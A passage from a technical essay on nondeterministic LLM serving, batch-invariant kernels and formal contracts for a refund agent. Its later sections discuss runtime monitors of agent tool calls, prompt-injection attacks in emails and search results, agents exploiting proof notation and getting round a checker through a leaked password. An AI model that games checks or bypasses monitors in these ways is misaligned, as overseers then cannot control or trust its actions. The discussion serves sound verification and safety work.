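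For matrix multiplication, they used a single tile size and a single tensor-core instruction for all shapes, and never split a sum between cores (a technique called split-K). In their test, these kernels ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, with the largest slowdowns at very small batch sizes. Gond and colleagues later measured the same kernels on matrices from Llama 3.1 8B and found a larger gap. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the 527 trillion of NVIDIA's library. Gond and colleagues attribute the gap to split-K and newer chip features, which NVIDIA's library uses and these kernels do not.

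Attention needs a different solution, because processing one long conversation on a single core could delay the whole server. Thinking Machines still splits the work, but fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. An ordinary kernel might cut 1,000 earlier tokens into four equal parts under one load and two under another, but the batch-invariant kernel always cuts them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. It also stores the new keys and values in the cache before computing attention, so it reads one continuous list however the server has divided the prompt.

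Thinking Machines measured the slowdown for a whole server by sending 1,000 requests, each with an answer of about 100 tokens, to Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, which is still 62% longer than the standard version.

### Later figures for SGLang and vLLM

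vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, have since added batch-invariant modes of their own. Gond and colleagues measured the cost of SGLang's mode, and Zhao and colleagues that of vLLM's. More recent measurements come from Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, and from Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*.

| Mode | Cost compared with the same program's standard mode | Measured by |
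|---|---|---|
| SGLang | 24% to 36% less throughput when all requests are available at the start | Gond and colleagues |
| SGLang | Median latency of 4.64 seconds instead of 2.15 at 12 requests per second, and 10.6 instead of 2.84 at 18 | Gond and colleagues |
| SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per output token | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM | Up to 74% less throughput | Zhao and colleagues |
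| vLLM | 117.5% to 149.5% more time for batches of four requests | Qi and colleagues |
| vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per output token | Xin and colleagues |

All four groups were presenting a competing method, so they had a reason to choose tests on which these modes do badly. The largest ratios also come partly from overload. If requests arrive faster than the slower mode can serve them, the queue keeps growing, so the measured latency depends on how long the test lasts. This happened in the runs where Xin and colleagues found the widest gaps.

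These modes also slow down requests that don't need repeatable answers, because they apply to the whole server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 845 tokens per second for ten requests and 931 for eleven. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Model developers have also adopted batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 among the systems that use them, and report that DeepSeek runs the model deterministically to help with debugging, analyse stability and make the later stages of training reproducible. These are internal purposes, so customers cannot infer that DeepSeek's public service gives repeatable answers.

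### Writing quickly and checking afterwards

Rounding changes only a few tokens in a typical reply, so recomputing every token with slow kernels is wasteful. LLM-42, a system Gond and colleagues published in January 2026, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them a few dozen at a time.

Suppose the refund agent's reply begins with "I", which the server computed from the prompt without mixing in other requests. The fast kernels continue with "can", "offer" and "a". The server sends all four tokens through the model in a single pass to get the model's next token after each one. If the model gives "can" after "I" but "refund" after "can", the server keeps "can", replaces "offer" with "refund", deletes "a" and continues from there, sending the customer only checked tokens.

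The check gives the same result every time because its pass always has the same size, which fixes the order of addition in most kernels. If the last group of tokens is too short, the server pads it. The server also replaces the fast kernels' cached keys and values with those from the check, because a rounding difference could otherwise remain in the cache and change a later token. Each check produces at least one new token, so the server eventually finishes even a reply that fails every check.

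Checking takes much less time per token than writing because the model can process existing tokens in parallel. Larger groups make each check more efficient, but the server discards more work after a mismatch. It recomputed 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46.4% with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check 32 tokens from each of eight requests in one pass.

LLM-42 works well when few requests need repeatable answers. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's batch-invariant mode. When 2% of requests were marked as needing repeatable answers, median latency at 12 requests per second rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds.

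The evidence for LLM-42 is less favourable when every request needs repeatable outputs. In offline tests, where all requests are available at the start, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on every workload but one. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, whose own deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast as in the version Gond and colleagues used, so LLM-42 has probably lost part of its original advantage.

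The amount of wasted work also depends on the model. Gond and colleagues recomputed at most 11% of tokens in their offline tests with an 8-billion-parameter model. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the check rejected 18% of tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model, 24% from a 32-billion-parameter model and 45% from a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. They suggest that a small rounding difference in a mixture of experts can send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculation much more than rounding alone. MarginGate, a variant they describe, saves work by checking only where the leading token's margin is small enough for rounding to matter.

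The published version of LLM-42 cannot reuse cached work between requests. This would be expensive for the shop, whose agent sends the same policy text with every message. Each check also briefly pauses all other requests, including those that do not need repeatable answers.

### Giving every request the same shape

CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, needs no check because its kernels always receive the same size of input. It processes each new prompt alone, so other requests cannot affect that step. It then generates answers in a batch of fixed size, 256 in the published tests, and fills any empty places with dummy tokens.

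Even at a fixed batch size, a request's position in the batch can affect two operations, so CoRun handles them separately. It switches off split-KV while generating answers and makes the processors combine their partial sums in a fixed order. Each request also has its own random number generator, so a fixed seed gives the same random numbers wherever the request is in the batch.

CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode across three large models and six workloads. In one decoding step with 32 requests, the standard kernels took 19.4 milliseconds, the batch-invariant kernels took 88.4 and CoRun took 32.6. Most of CoRun's remaining slowdown comes from processing prompts one at a time. In a test with 300 requests taken from real traffic, CoRun generated no answers for the first 30 seconds. Standard vLLM finished the entire job in 37 seconds, and the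 batch-invariant mode finished in 124.

Dummy tokens add a lot of overhead when the server has few requests. With only one active request, padding to more than 64 places makes CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode. CoRun therefore suits large jobs, such as running a benchmark, better than a shop whose customers write at unpredictable times.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the output does not depend on the batch if the kernels behave as the paper describes. They checked this with 32 prompts on each of three models. Each answer had at most eight tokens, and rounding usually changes the text much later than that. But they also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens exactly, so the test could have detected rounding differences that left the text unchanged.

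BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, lets prompts share a pass through the model. The operator fixes the batch size, say at four, and sorts requests into classes by length. The server pads every prompt in a class to the same width, a multiple of 64 tokens. A protected request is therefore always processed in a table of the same size, whatever the other three requests contain. A second version packs all the prompts into one long row, with the protected request at the end, and generates an answer only for that request.

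Qi and colleagues ran each protected request ten times, alongside different requests each time. With ordinary padding, which adjusts to the longest request in the batch, only 52.6% of pairs of runs gave the same text, compared with all of them under BlockLock. In vLLM, the table version increased the average time by 5.4% to 6.9%, while the batch-invariant mode increased it by more than 100%. The padding can add much more time when lengths vary, and on one group of code-editing requests BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary padding.

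The guarantee holds only for one batch size. If the shop's request runs with three others at noon and alone at night, the two outputs may differ unless the server fills the three empty places. Qi and colleagues also report that their version of CoRun took more than three times as long as BlockLock. That comparison used four requests in a batch padded to 256, which is close to the worst case for CoRun.

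They found one problem that a fixed shape does not solve. On an NVIDIA H100, a single prompt sent repeatedly, with no other requests, still gave different texts at temperature zero. At one decoding step, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 increment, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. The variation stopped when they switched off the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. They do not identify the mechanism inside that kernel. The case is an exception to Thinking Machines' claim that the usual forward pass is run-to-run deterministic, so an operator has to test each installation before relying on any of these methods.

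### Fixing only what chooses the kernel

Many fast kernels already produce bit-identical results for a request in any batch if their settings stay the same. Results vary because the code that chooses the kernel and its settings does so based on batch size. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and holds a few of the values in that code constant.

An engineer first writes the selection code in a small language that Detent can analyse. Detent traces every path by which the batch could influence the choice, and finds the smallest set of values that, when fixed, blocks all of them. For attention in Llama 3.1 70B, the selection code contains 8,076 values, and fixing three is enough. Detent then measures which constants are fastest for the expected traffic. This took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. The kernels themselves must still be batch-invariant, so Xin and colleagues modified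 the attention kernel to use parts of a fixed size.

A server could switch freely between kernels that agree bit for bit, but the source code doesn't show which ones do. In one model, all 18 tuned settings for the expert layers gave identical bits, but in another, switching between two tile widths for attention changed 31 of 32 token probabilities.

With constants tuned for the load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. When Xin and colleagues lowered the load so that no queue built up, those modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report.

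They also served 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. On standard SGLang, the text changed with the load for 790 problems with one model and 484 with the other, and the final answer changed for 33 and 16. In SGLang's deterministic mode, no text changed. Detent used different constants at the two higher loads, but they happened to produce identical texts. At the lowest load, its constants split the attention sums, which could change the text. An operator who retunes Detent may therefore change the outputs, as a software update might.

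If traffic changes and the operator does not retune the server's constants, the server can become very slow. With constants tuned for short chats, a server took 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with the right constants, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds.

Detent, like CoRun and BlockLock, guarantees the same output only on the same hardware, with the same software version and the same number of processors. The tree-based kernels described in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* remove the need for the same number of processors. A separate problem arises with some compressed eight-bit number formats, where the server picks one scale for all the numbers in the batch. A very large value in another customer's request then changes how the server rounds the shop's numbers. Xin and colleagues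 advise using fixed scales or a separate scale for each token.

### More digits

Yuan and colleagues change the number format instead of the order of addition. Their method, LayerCast, stores a model's weights in BF16 to save memory and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation, which makes the arithmetic slower than in BF16.

LayerCast makes changed tokens much rarer but cannot rule them out, because FP32 reduces rounding differences without removing them. Batch-invariant kernels remove the rounding differences caused by batching, so batching can no longer change the choice between nearly tied tokens.

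Unlike most of the serving methods, including batch-invariant serving, computing with more digits also reduces the differences between types of processor and between software versions.

### Agreement between different kernels

A server may also switch from one kernel to another that does the same job, for example after an update. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* tests whether using INT8 can make two such kernels give identical results. INT8 stores weights and intermediate values as whole numbers from −128 to 127, with separate scales to convert them back. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition has no effect unless the total grows too large to store.

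The kernels still produce different results because they have to multiply each total by two scales and round the result. Suppose a total is 900, the scales are 0.37 and 0.29, and the computer keeps three significant digits. Multiplying 900 by 0.37 gives 333, and multiplying that by 0.29 gives 96.57, which rounds to 96.6. A kernel that multiplies the scales first gets 0.1073, rounds it to 0.107, and multiplies that by 900 to get 96.3.

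If both scales are powers of two, each multiplication changes only the exponent of a binary number and leaves its digits unchanged. Both kernels then round once, at the same point, and get the same answer. With ordinary scales, two common kernels agreed exactly at only 8 of 196 layers in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and produced different text for all eight prompts. With power-of-two scales, they agreed at all 196 layers, and the texts matched for all eight prompts in that model and in two larger ones.

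The effect on quality was small. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.32% in the smallest model, fell by 0.28% in the next and rose by 0.48% in the largest. An earlier attempt raised it by 157%, almost entirely because it changed the scales without recalculating the weights to match. These results come from eight prompts on one graphics card. They cover only the matrix multiplications with weights, so attention and RMSNorm could still make the output depend on the batch.

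### Why "within a tolerance" is not enough

Engineers often accept a new kernel if its results match those of a trusted one within a small tolerance. The INT8 paper tested a set of such checks, with a tolerance of one BF16 step, by deliberately introducing faults into a kernel's final stage, such as cutting digits off instead of rounding. Four of the five kinds of fault passed every check in every trial because they never changed a number by more than one step. The tolerance could not be tighter, since two correct kernels can also differ by one step. Giving the two kernels different inputs, a much cruder mistake, changed results by tens of thousands of steps and was easy to catch.

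This tolerance applied to the output of each layer, but a tolerance on the logits has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer accepts any kernel whose logits are within 0.125 of the reference. In the reference run, "approve" has a logit of 20.125 and "decline" has 20.000. A new kernel swaps these values. Both logits are within the tolerance, but the refund agent now declines the refund. The check would guarantee the same token only where the top logit in the reference run exceeds the next highest by more than 0.25.

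A tolerance test can still catch large errors, such as loading the wrong weights. If the shop wants the same decision from a new kernel, it needs either exact equality or a record of how far ahead the leading token was at each step.

### Is repeatability worth having?

Suppose the agent pays out 160 dollars when the limit is 100. To reproduce the failure on an ordinary server, an engineer needs the message, the seed and the whole history of the batch. On a batch-invariant server, the message and seed are enough if the software and hardware have not changed. Gond and colleagues add that some programming errors appear only with particular batches, which makes them hard to isolate without this kind of control. Thinking Machines complains that engineers who expect small random differences tend to loosen a failing test, even though the difference may be a real bug.

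Auditors could use repeatability to check that a provider ran the model it claimed to run. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so an auditor has to verify that the stated inputs produce the stated result. The paper is mainly about how developers build and train models, but the argument also applies to single answers. An auditor with the same weights, hardware and settings could rerun a request and compare the outputs bit by bit. Few customers of a commercial service have all three, so in practice the provider would have to give an auditor access.

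The strongest experimental evidence for repeatability comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its higher-scoring answers more likely. The training software has to recompute how probable each token was when the model wrote it. If it rounds differently from the server that generated the answers, the two sets of probabilities differ even though the weights are the same. In one run by Xin and colleagues, the probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step.

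The mismatch can ruin training. In a second experiment, with a small model and standard kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent's kernels on both sides, the probabilities matched exactly and the reward reached 0.843, but each token took 18% longer. Xin and colleagues used a setup already known to collapse in BF16, so the result does not show how common such failures are. A standard statistical correction can also prevent collapse without exact matching. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines, training ran smoothly with the correction but collapsed when nothing was done about the mismatch.

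*Stochastic CHAOS* objects that a single fixed output hides the range of things a model might do. This matters for testing because the models in Larsen's study fully complied with some harmful requests in only a few of 20 runs, and a tester who saw one fixed answer to each request would have missed many of these failures. Gond and colleagues cite the paper and partly agree. They want repeatable answers for evaluations and safety audits but think creative tasks benefit from variation, so repeatability in LLM-42 can be set for each request.

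The objection is much weaker against repeatable servers than against greedy decoding. On a batch-invariant server, a tester can draw answers with a thousand different seeds, see the model's full variety, and reproduce any answer later. Xin and colleagues did this with 512 answers from each of three models, sampled at temperature 1. Every answer was identical when they repeated it with other requests in the batch.

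This works only if the sampler is also independent of the batch. In their tests, SGLang's deterministic mode did not meet this condition. A seeded answer changed in all 20 cases where one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, but it stayed the same when every request sampled by temperature alone.

The objection is right only in warning that a team that can get the same answer every time may test one seed, see a correct refusal and stop there. The shop can avoid this by testing many seeds before launch, then giving each live message a fresh seed and storing that seed with the order. Customers still get varied replies, and if one complains, an engineer can reproduce the exact reply.

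## Contracts that fix more conditions or allow a set of outputs

An operator can offer two kinds of contract that don't involve probabilities. If its server can reproduce a reply exactly, the operator can promise to do so. In the notation y = f(x, s, b), this contract fixes the seed s and enough of the serving conditions b to leave only one possible output. The other kind leaves s and b open and promises something that is true of every output they allow.

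### Writing the serving conditions into the contract

For the refund agent, a contract of the first kind could read:

- **Precondition:** two calls send the same x and the same seed, and both run on the same model weights, software version, and type and number of processors, with batch-invariant mode on.
- **Postcondition:** both calls return the same tokens.

This postcondition compares two runs, so no single reply can break it. To detect a breach, the shop has to store replies and repeat requests.

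Specifying the software version may not be enough. vLLM chooses between two kernels for the same eight-bit layer based on the hardware and built-in rules of thumb, and the two can produce different text. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* warns that regression tests, stored evaluations and audit records usually assume the choice of kernel has no effect. The contract therefore has to specify the kernel or require the power-of-two scales that made the two kernels agree in the paper's tests. Requiring the scales makes the precondition easier to meet, because switching between those kernels no longer breaks it.

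Under Meyer's scheme, the client is responsible for a failed precondition. It would make little sense to hold the shop responsible for its provider's processors, so on a shared service the precondition should cover only the request and the seed, and the provider should guarantee the rest. For example, the provider could promise to serve a given model until a given date on one version of SGLang, in the deterministic mode that LMSYS describes. If it then changed its processors and the replies changed, it would have broken its promise. A shop that runs its own server has to maintain these conditions itself.

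### What "in principle" means

Whether a prompt determines a model's output in principle depends on what counts as input.

If a provider records a call's seed, weights, kernels, processors, cache state and every other request in each batch, that record determines the reply on most servers, and an engineer can reproduce it. On some servers, the record would also need details that operators don't normally log, such as the order in which cores finished. Qi and colleagues saw the text for a single prompt vary on one server, and nobody has yet identified what the record for that server would have to contain.

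The shop cannot put the batch in its precondition, because some of the requests that will share the server with its own have not been sent yet. Other customers may send them while the model is replying, and the provider doesn't know them in advance either. A log can list them afterwards, but a precondition has to be true before the call.

So the conditions a caller can state and control beforehand don't determine the output, although a full record of the machine may. This is true of a particular service, not of language models in general. With batch-invariant kernels and a fixed seed, other requests no longer affect the result, and a short list of conditions determines it.

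### Repeatable but wrong

Besides allowing replays and audits, repeatability means regression tests need fewer runs. The shop can store a few thousand prompts with their replies and run each prompt once after a software change. If a reply differs, the change caused it, whereas on an ordinary server the cause might be the batch.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a correct reply to one prompt doesn't guarantee a correct reply to another. Suppose the agent correctly refuses "My kettle broke, order A173", and another customer writes "The kettle I bought has stopped working, order A174". The developer has some reason to expect another refusal but can't be certain of it. Testing 10,000 prompts on a repeatable server shows how the agent will answer those 10,000, but nearly all live messages will be new.

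The exception is a service with a short list of possible inputs. If customers could only choose from 20 products and 25 complaints, the shop could run all 500 combinations, correct the bad replies and be certain of the rest. It could then store the replies and stop paying for the model.

### A promise about every possible output

A contract of the second kind leaves the seed and the serving conditions open. It promises that

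for all x satisfying A, and for all s and b: Q(x, f(x, s, b)) holds

Here A is the precondition on the request, Q is the property the output must have, and s and b range over all the values that can occur in service. In other words, every member of Y(x) has property Q.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) works out the logic of such promises for programs that deliberately leave some choices open. Each branch begins with a condition, called its guard. The machine may run any branch whose guard is true, and if no guard is true, the program aborts. One example program finds the position of the largest value in a list. For the list 3, 7, 7, counting positions from zero, it may return 1 or 2, and both are correct.

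Dijkstra admitted that he had resisted the idea. On the unreliable machines he was used to, a program that didn't reproduce its results usually meant a hardware fault. He changed his mind because the theory was much simpler if it didn't have to exclude such programs.

His central definition is the weakest precondition, wp(S, R). It is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which program S is certain to finish with R true. For a set of guarded branches,

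wp(S, R) = at least one guard is true, and every branch whose guard is true is certain to establish R

A crude model of the refund agent has two branches:

- If the claim is valid, the agent may pay the amount claimed.
- In every case, the agent may refuse.

Let R be "no refund above 100 dollars". Refusing always satisfies R, and paying satisfies it if the claim is for at most 100 dollars. The weakest precondition is therefore that the claim is invalid or for at most 100 dollars. Now let R be "the agent pays the claim if it is valid". The second branch is always available and never pays, so the program is certain to satisfy R only when the claim is invalid, however often the agent pays valid claims in practice.

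Computer scientists call this reading of choice "demonic" because it treats the branch as if an opponent who wanted R to fail had picked it. In ordinary use a random seed picks the branch, so this reading can be too pessimistic. It is more realistic when someone can resend a request until the agent gives the answer they want.

Two of Dijkstra's rules are useful for the shop's contract. The first is that if a program is certain to establish P and also certain to establish Q, it is certain to establish both, so the shop can check a clause about format separately from a clause about the limit. The second is that if a deterministic program is certain to establish "P or Q" from a given starting state, it is certain to establish P or certain to establish Q, whereas a nondeterministic program might establish only P on one run and only Q on another. For example, given a valid claim for 60 dollars,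 the agent in the crude model is certain to either pay or refuse, but neither outcome is certain on its own.

### Replacing a program with a more predictable one

Every open branch must establish R, so removing a branch preserves the guarantee as long as another remains open. Computer scientists call this refinement. Program S′ refines S if wp(S, R) implies wp(S′, R) for every R, so S′ guarantees everything S does. Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, construct programs in steps that each preserve correctness. Morgan (1988), in *The specification statement*, extended Dijkstra's language so that a specification can stand in for an unwritten part of a program, under the same weakest-precondition rules. A developer can start with "return any position of the largest value" and end with code that always returns the first such position.

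Lowering top-p, fixing the seed and switching to greedy decoding all refine a sampler, provided nothing else about the calculation changes. Switching a greedy server to batch-invariant kernels may not be a refinement, because the new kernels round differently and can produce text that the old server never produced under any load. A shop that based its promise on what the old server could produce has to check that promise again, as it would after a change of model.

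Refinement also fails to protect secrets, because it preserves claims about each output taken alone, but not claims about what a reader can infer from that output. In later work, Morgan gives the example of a program that may set a visible variable to any value, which can be refined into one that copies a hidden variable into the visible one. Suppose the refund agent must give each complaint a four-digit reference number, and the specification allows any number. Code that always uses the last four digits of the customer's bank card meets the specification, but everyone who sees the reference learns part of the card number.

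### Why a model alone seldom keeps such a promise

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a sampler without truncation can in theory produce any sequence of tokens up to the length limit. Y(x), the set of possible outputs for prompt x, therefore contains both a polite refusal and a command to refund 10,000 dollars. If the model's output goes straight to the refund software, "no refund above 100 dollars" cannot be guaranteed for any x.

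Suppose the 10,000-dollar command takes twelve tokens, each with a chance of one in a thousand. The whole command then has a chance of 10^−36, and no customer will ever see it, but a promise "for all s" forbids it however unlikely it is. A real generator with a 64-bit seed has only about 1.8 × 10^19 starting points, so very probably none of them leads to this command. The promise may therefore be true of the actual software, but nobody could confirm it without trying every seed for every message.

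Truncation removes tokens by rank or probability, regardless of what they mean. If the first digit of an improper amount is the second most likely token, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps it. Greedy decoding may leave only one text in Y(x), and that text may well be harmless, but proving this for every message a customer might write is not practical for a model with billions of weights.

The model's software guarantees some simple properties, such as a maximum reply length of 1,000 tokens. This limit holds for every seed and every batch because the loop that calls the model stops when it reaches the limit. Developers can guarantee more useful properties in the same way.

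### Checks on a single command

In constrained decoding, a program works out before each step which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities exactly zero. Suppose the agent writes amounts one digit at a time, and the permitted amounts are whole dollars from 0 to 100. After "10", the next token can be another 0 or the closing bracket, but after "16" it can only be the closing bracket, so the agent can't write 160 whatever the seed or rounding differences.

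However, a model that would otherwise have written 160 may now write 16, which satisfies the rule but gives the customer the wrong amount. A reply may also reach the length limit before the closing bracket, so the guarantee covers only completed outputs, just as a guarantee in Hoare's notation covers only programs that finish.

The shop can also leave the model free and check its command before any money moves. Once the software has rejected anything that isn't an amount of money, the check has two branches:

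- If the amount is at most 100 dollars, pay it.
- If the amount is more than 100 dollars, refuse to pay and tell the agent why.

For any amount, one of the guards is true, and both branches establish "no refund above 100 dollars". The weakest precondition is therefore true in every state, whatever the model writes. The proof doesn't depend on f, so it still holds if the shop raises the temperature or replaces the model. But it assumes that the refund software accepts commands only from this check.

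But three refunds of 60 dollars for the same kettle would all pass, for a total of 180 dollars. To prevent this, the check has to account for earlier commands.

### Rules for a sequence of commands

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a monitor that applies contracts to the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls. A developer writes rules with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually", and the software turns each rule into a small state machine that processes the calls in order. One example requires an approval before any refund and sets a limit of 42 dollars. If an agent with approval proposes a 50-dollar refund, the monitor rejects the call before it runs and returns an explanation so the agent can try something else. The monitor can also keep running totals, so a limit of 100 dollars per order would stop the second 60-dollar refund for the kettle.

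ContrAgent was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in settings such as banks and hotels. A written policy permits some tasks and forbids others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
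| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the policy in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still stopped 98%, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%. The monitor enforced the same rules on both models but could not make the weaker one more capable of completing permitted tasks.

A guarantee for every run covers only the rules that somebody has written. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, the same rules caught about 75%. They attribute the misses mainly to gaps in the rules. The lower figure is a reason for caution about the 98% in the live test. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

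ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report every tool call accurately. It also cannot detect harm that consists only of words. When the researchers replayed attacks with instructions hidden in emails or search results, 82% of the attacks that the monitor missed involved no malicious tool call.

### Why the shop cannot guarantee a helpful answer

A monitor can enforce the rule "never refund more than the limit" by blocking the call that would break it. It cannot do the same for a rule that the agent must eventually confirm each refund to the customer, because the confirmation may still come as long as the conversation is unfinished. ContrAgent reminds the agent of a missing confirmation and records a failure if the session ends without one, but it cannot make the model write the confirmation.

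Simple programs also can't test whether a reply "answers helpfully." A second model could judge the replies, but the shop's promise would then be about the judge's labels, which can vary between runs on the same text.

The shop can make a weaker guarantee that every claim will either be paid or reach an employee. Its software can send every unpaid claim to an employee when the conversation ends, even if it ends in an error. The guarantee then holds for every s and b, although neither outcome is certain by itself.

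### A proof with every command

Fixed rules can forbid more than they need to. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent has 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A limit of 600 euros per night keeps the total within budget, but it would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the three nights together cost only 1,900 euros.

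In their system, the agent may make any call it can prove keeps the contract. It sends a formal proof with each call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. The agent must prove that the contract will hold in every state the call could lead to, including states during the call, regardless of any information the agent cannot see. This is Dijkstra's weakest precondition, with the outcome "chosen against the requester". The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that could word it might redefine a symbol to make it trivially true. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited notation this way.

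Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the agent fails to find a proof in time, the call doesn't run, so a weak agent gets less done but does not break the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for any agent, even a malicious one, if the assumptions about the rest of the system are true. They leave for later work how often agents would find the proofs they need and what resources this would take.

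Their travel contract also includes a model whose answers could vary. The agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and a language model with a fixed prompt gives the ratings. The system stores each rating and returns it if the agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence. In their example, a hotel gets a 5, the agent asks again, and the rating is still 5. Storing the rating makes it repeatable at any temperature without special kernels and prevents the agent from asking until it gets a better number, but it also preserves a bad first rating.

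The proofs are about a model of the world, so the guarantee also depends on how well that model fits the world. The assumptions concern the system and its surroundings, and none requires the agent to be honest. The right-hand column below applies the assumptions to the shop.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof that a payment is within the limit |
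| The description of each tool covers everything it can do | The refund software retries after a timeout and pays twice |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the system's own actions keep it there | An automatic correction at the start of a session pays more than the limit |
| The system runs as specified | An operator installs a version that skips the check |
| The records match the world | The payment company charges a fee that the shop's ledger leaves out |
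| The contract expresses what the parties want | The limit applies to each order, and a customer splits one purchase into two |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds a password for the payment account |

Most of these failures would also defeat the simple 100-dollar check, although it needs no proof checker. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record, before they sign, who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. For the refund agent, the payment company could be responsible for undisclosed fees, but only the shop can decide whether its limit should apply per order or per customer.

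## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

The shop cannot guarantee that its agent will settle every claim as the policy requires, but it may be able to promise that the agent will do so at least 99 times in 100. A contract that includes such a probability is a probabilistic contract. Engineers already write requirements like this for machines. In *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, Hampus and Nyberg give the example of a system that must have less than a 0.05 chance of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours.

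*Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) extends assume-guarantee contracts to systems that behave partly at random. An ordinary contract (A, G) requires every run under the assumption A to meet the guarantee G, while a probabilistic contract requires this only with a probability of at least p. The contracts cover both reliability, the chance that a run keeps the guarantee from start to finish, and availability, the share of the time during which the guarantee holds. An agent that handles each message correctly with an independent chance of 0.99 has an availability of 99%, but its reliability over a conversation of 100 messages is only 37%.

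Delahaye and colleagues also show that software can check such contracts by reducing the question to standard verification problems. This requires a mathematical description of the system and its probabilities, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model and everything customers might write to it. The shop therefore has to decide what p is the probability of, and then estimate it from test runs.

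### Seeds have known odds and batches do not

If the shop's software picks a fresh seed for each call, with every seed equally likely, the chance that a given request fails is well defined. The batch depends on traffic and follows no such rule. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) handles both cases by labelling each input in a contract as probabilistic or non-deterministic. A non-deterministic input can take any permitted value, and the contract assigns no probabilities to those values.

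For a model call y = f(x, s, b), this leads to a mixed promise:

for every x satisfying A: min_b P_s[Q(x, f(x, s, b))] ≥ p

Q is the property the output must have, such as "the agent settles the claim as the policy requires". P_s is the share of seeds for which the output has that property. min_b takes the lowest such share over all serving conditions that can occur, so the supplier averages over seeds but has to allow for the worst batch.

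Suppose the agent's decision depends on a single token with two candidates, one right and one wrong. For a parcel returned on day 31, the right token leads by 0.125 on a quiet server and trails by 0.125 on a busy one. For the two-year-old kettle, the right token leads by 4 on the quiet server and 3.875 on the busy one.

| Request | Temperature | Chance of the right decision, quiet server | Busy server | Lowest |
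|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, day 31 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Parcel, day 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old kettle | 1 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Old kettle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so for each x and b the probability that the output has the property is either 1 or 0. The minimum is then 1 if every batch gives a right decision and 0 otherwise. For any p above zero, the mixed promise is therefore the same as the previous section's promise about every possible output. A supplier who quotes 99.5% for a greedy agent must be averaging over requests or batches, not seeds.

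A fixed seed has the same effect at any temperature, because it leaves no random draw for p to describe.

The formula also assumes that the batch does not depend on the seed. Suppose the agent fails for 1% of seeds on a quiet server and for a different 1% on a busy one. The promise holds at 0.99 because 99% of seeds succeed under each load. But someone who knew the seed in advance and could change the load could make the agent fail for 2% of seeds, because only 98% succeed under both loads.

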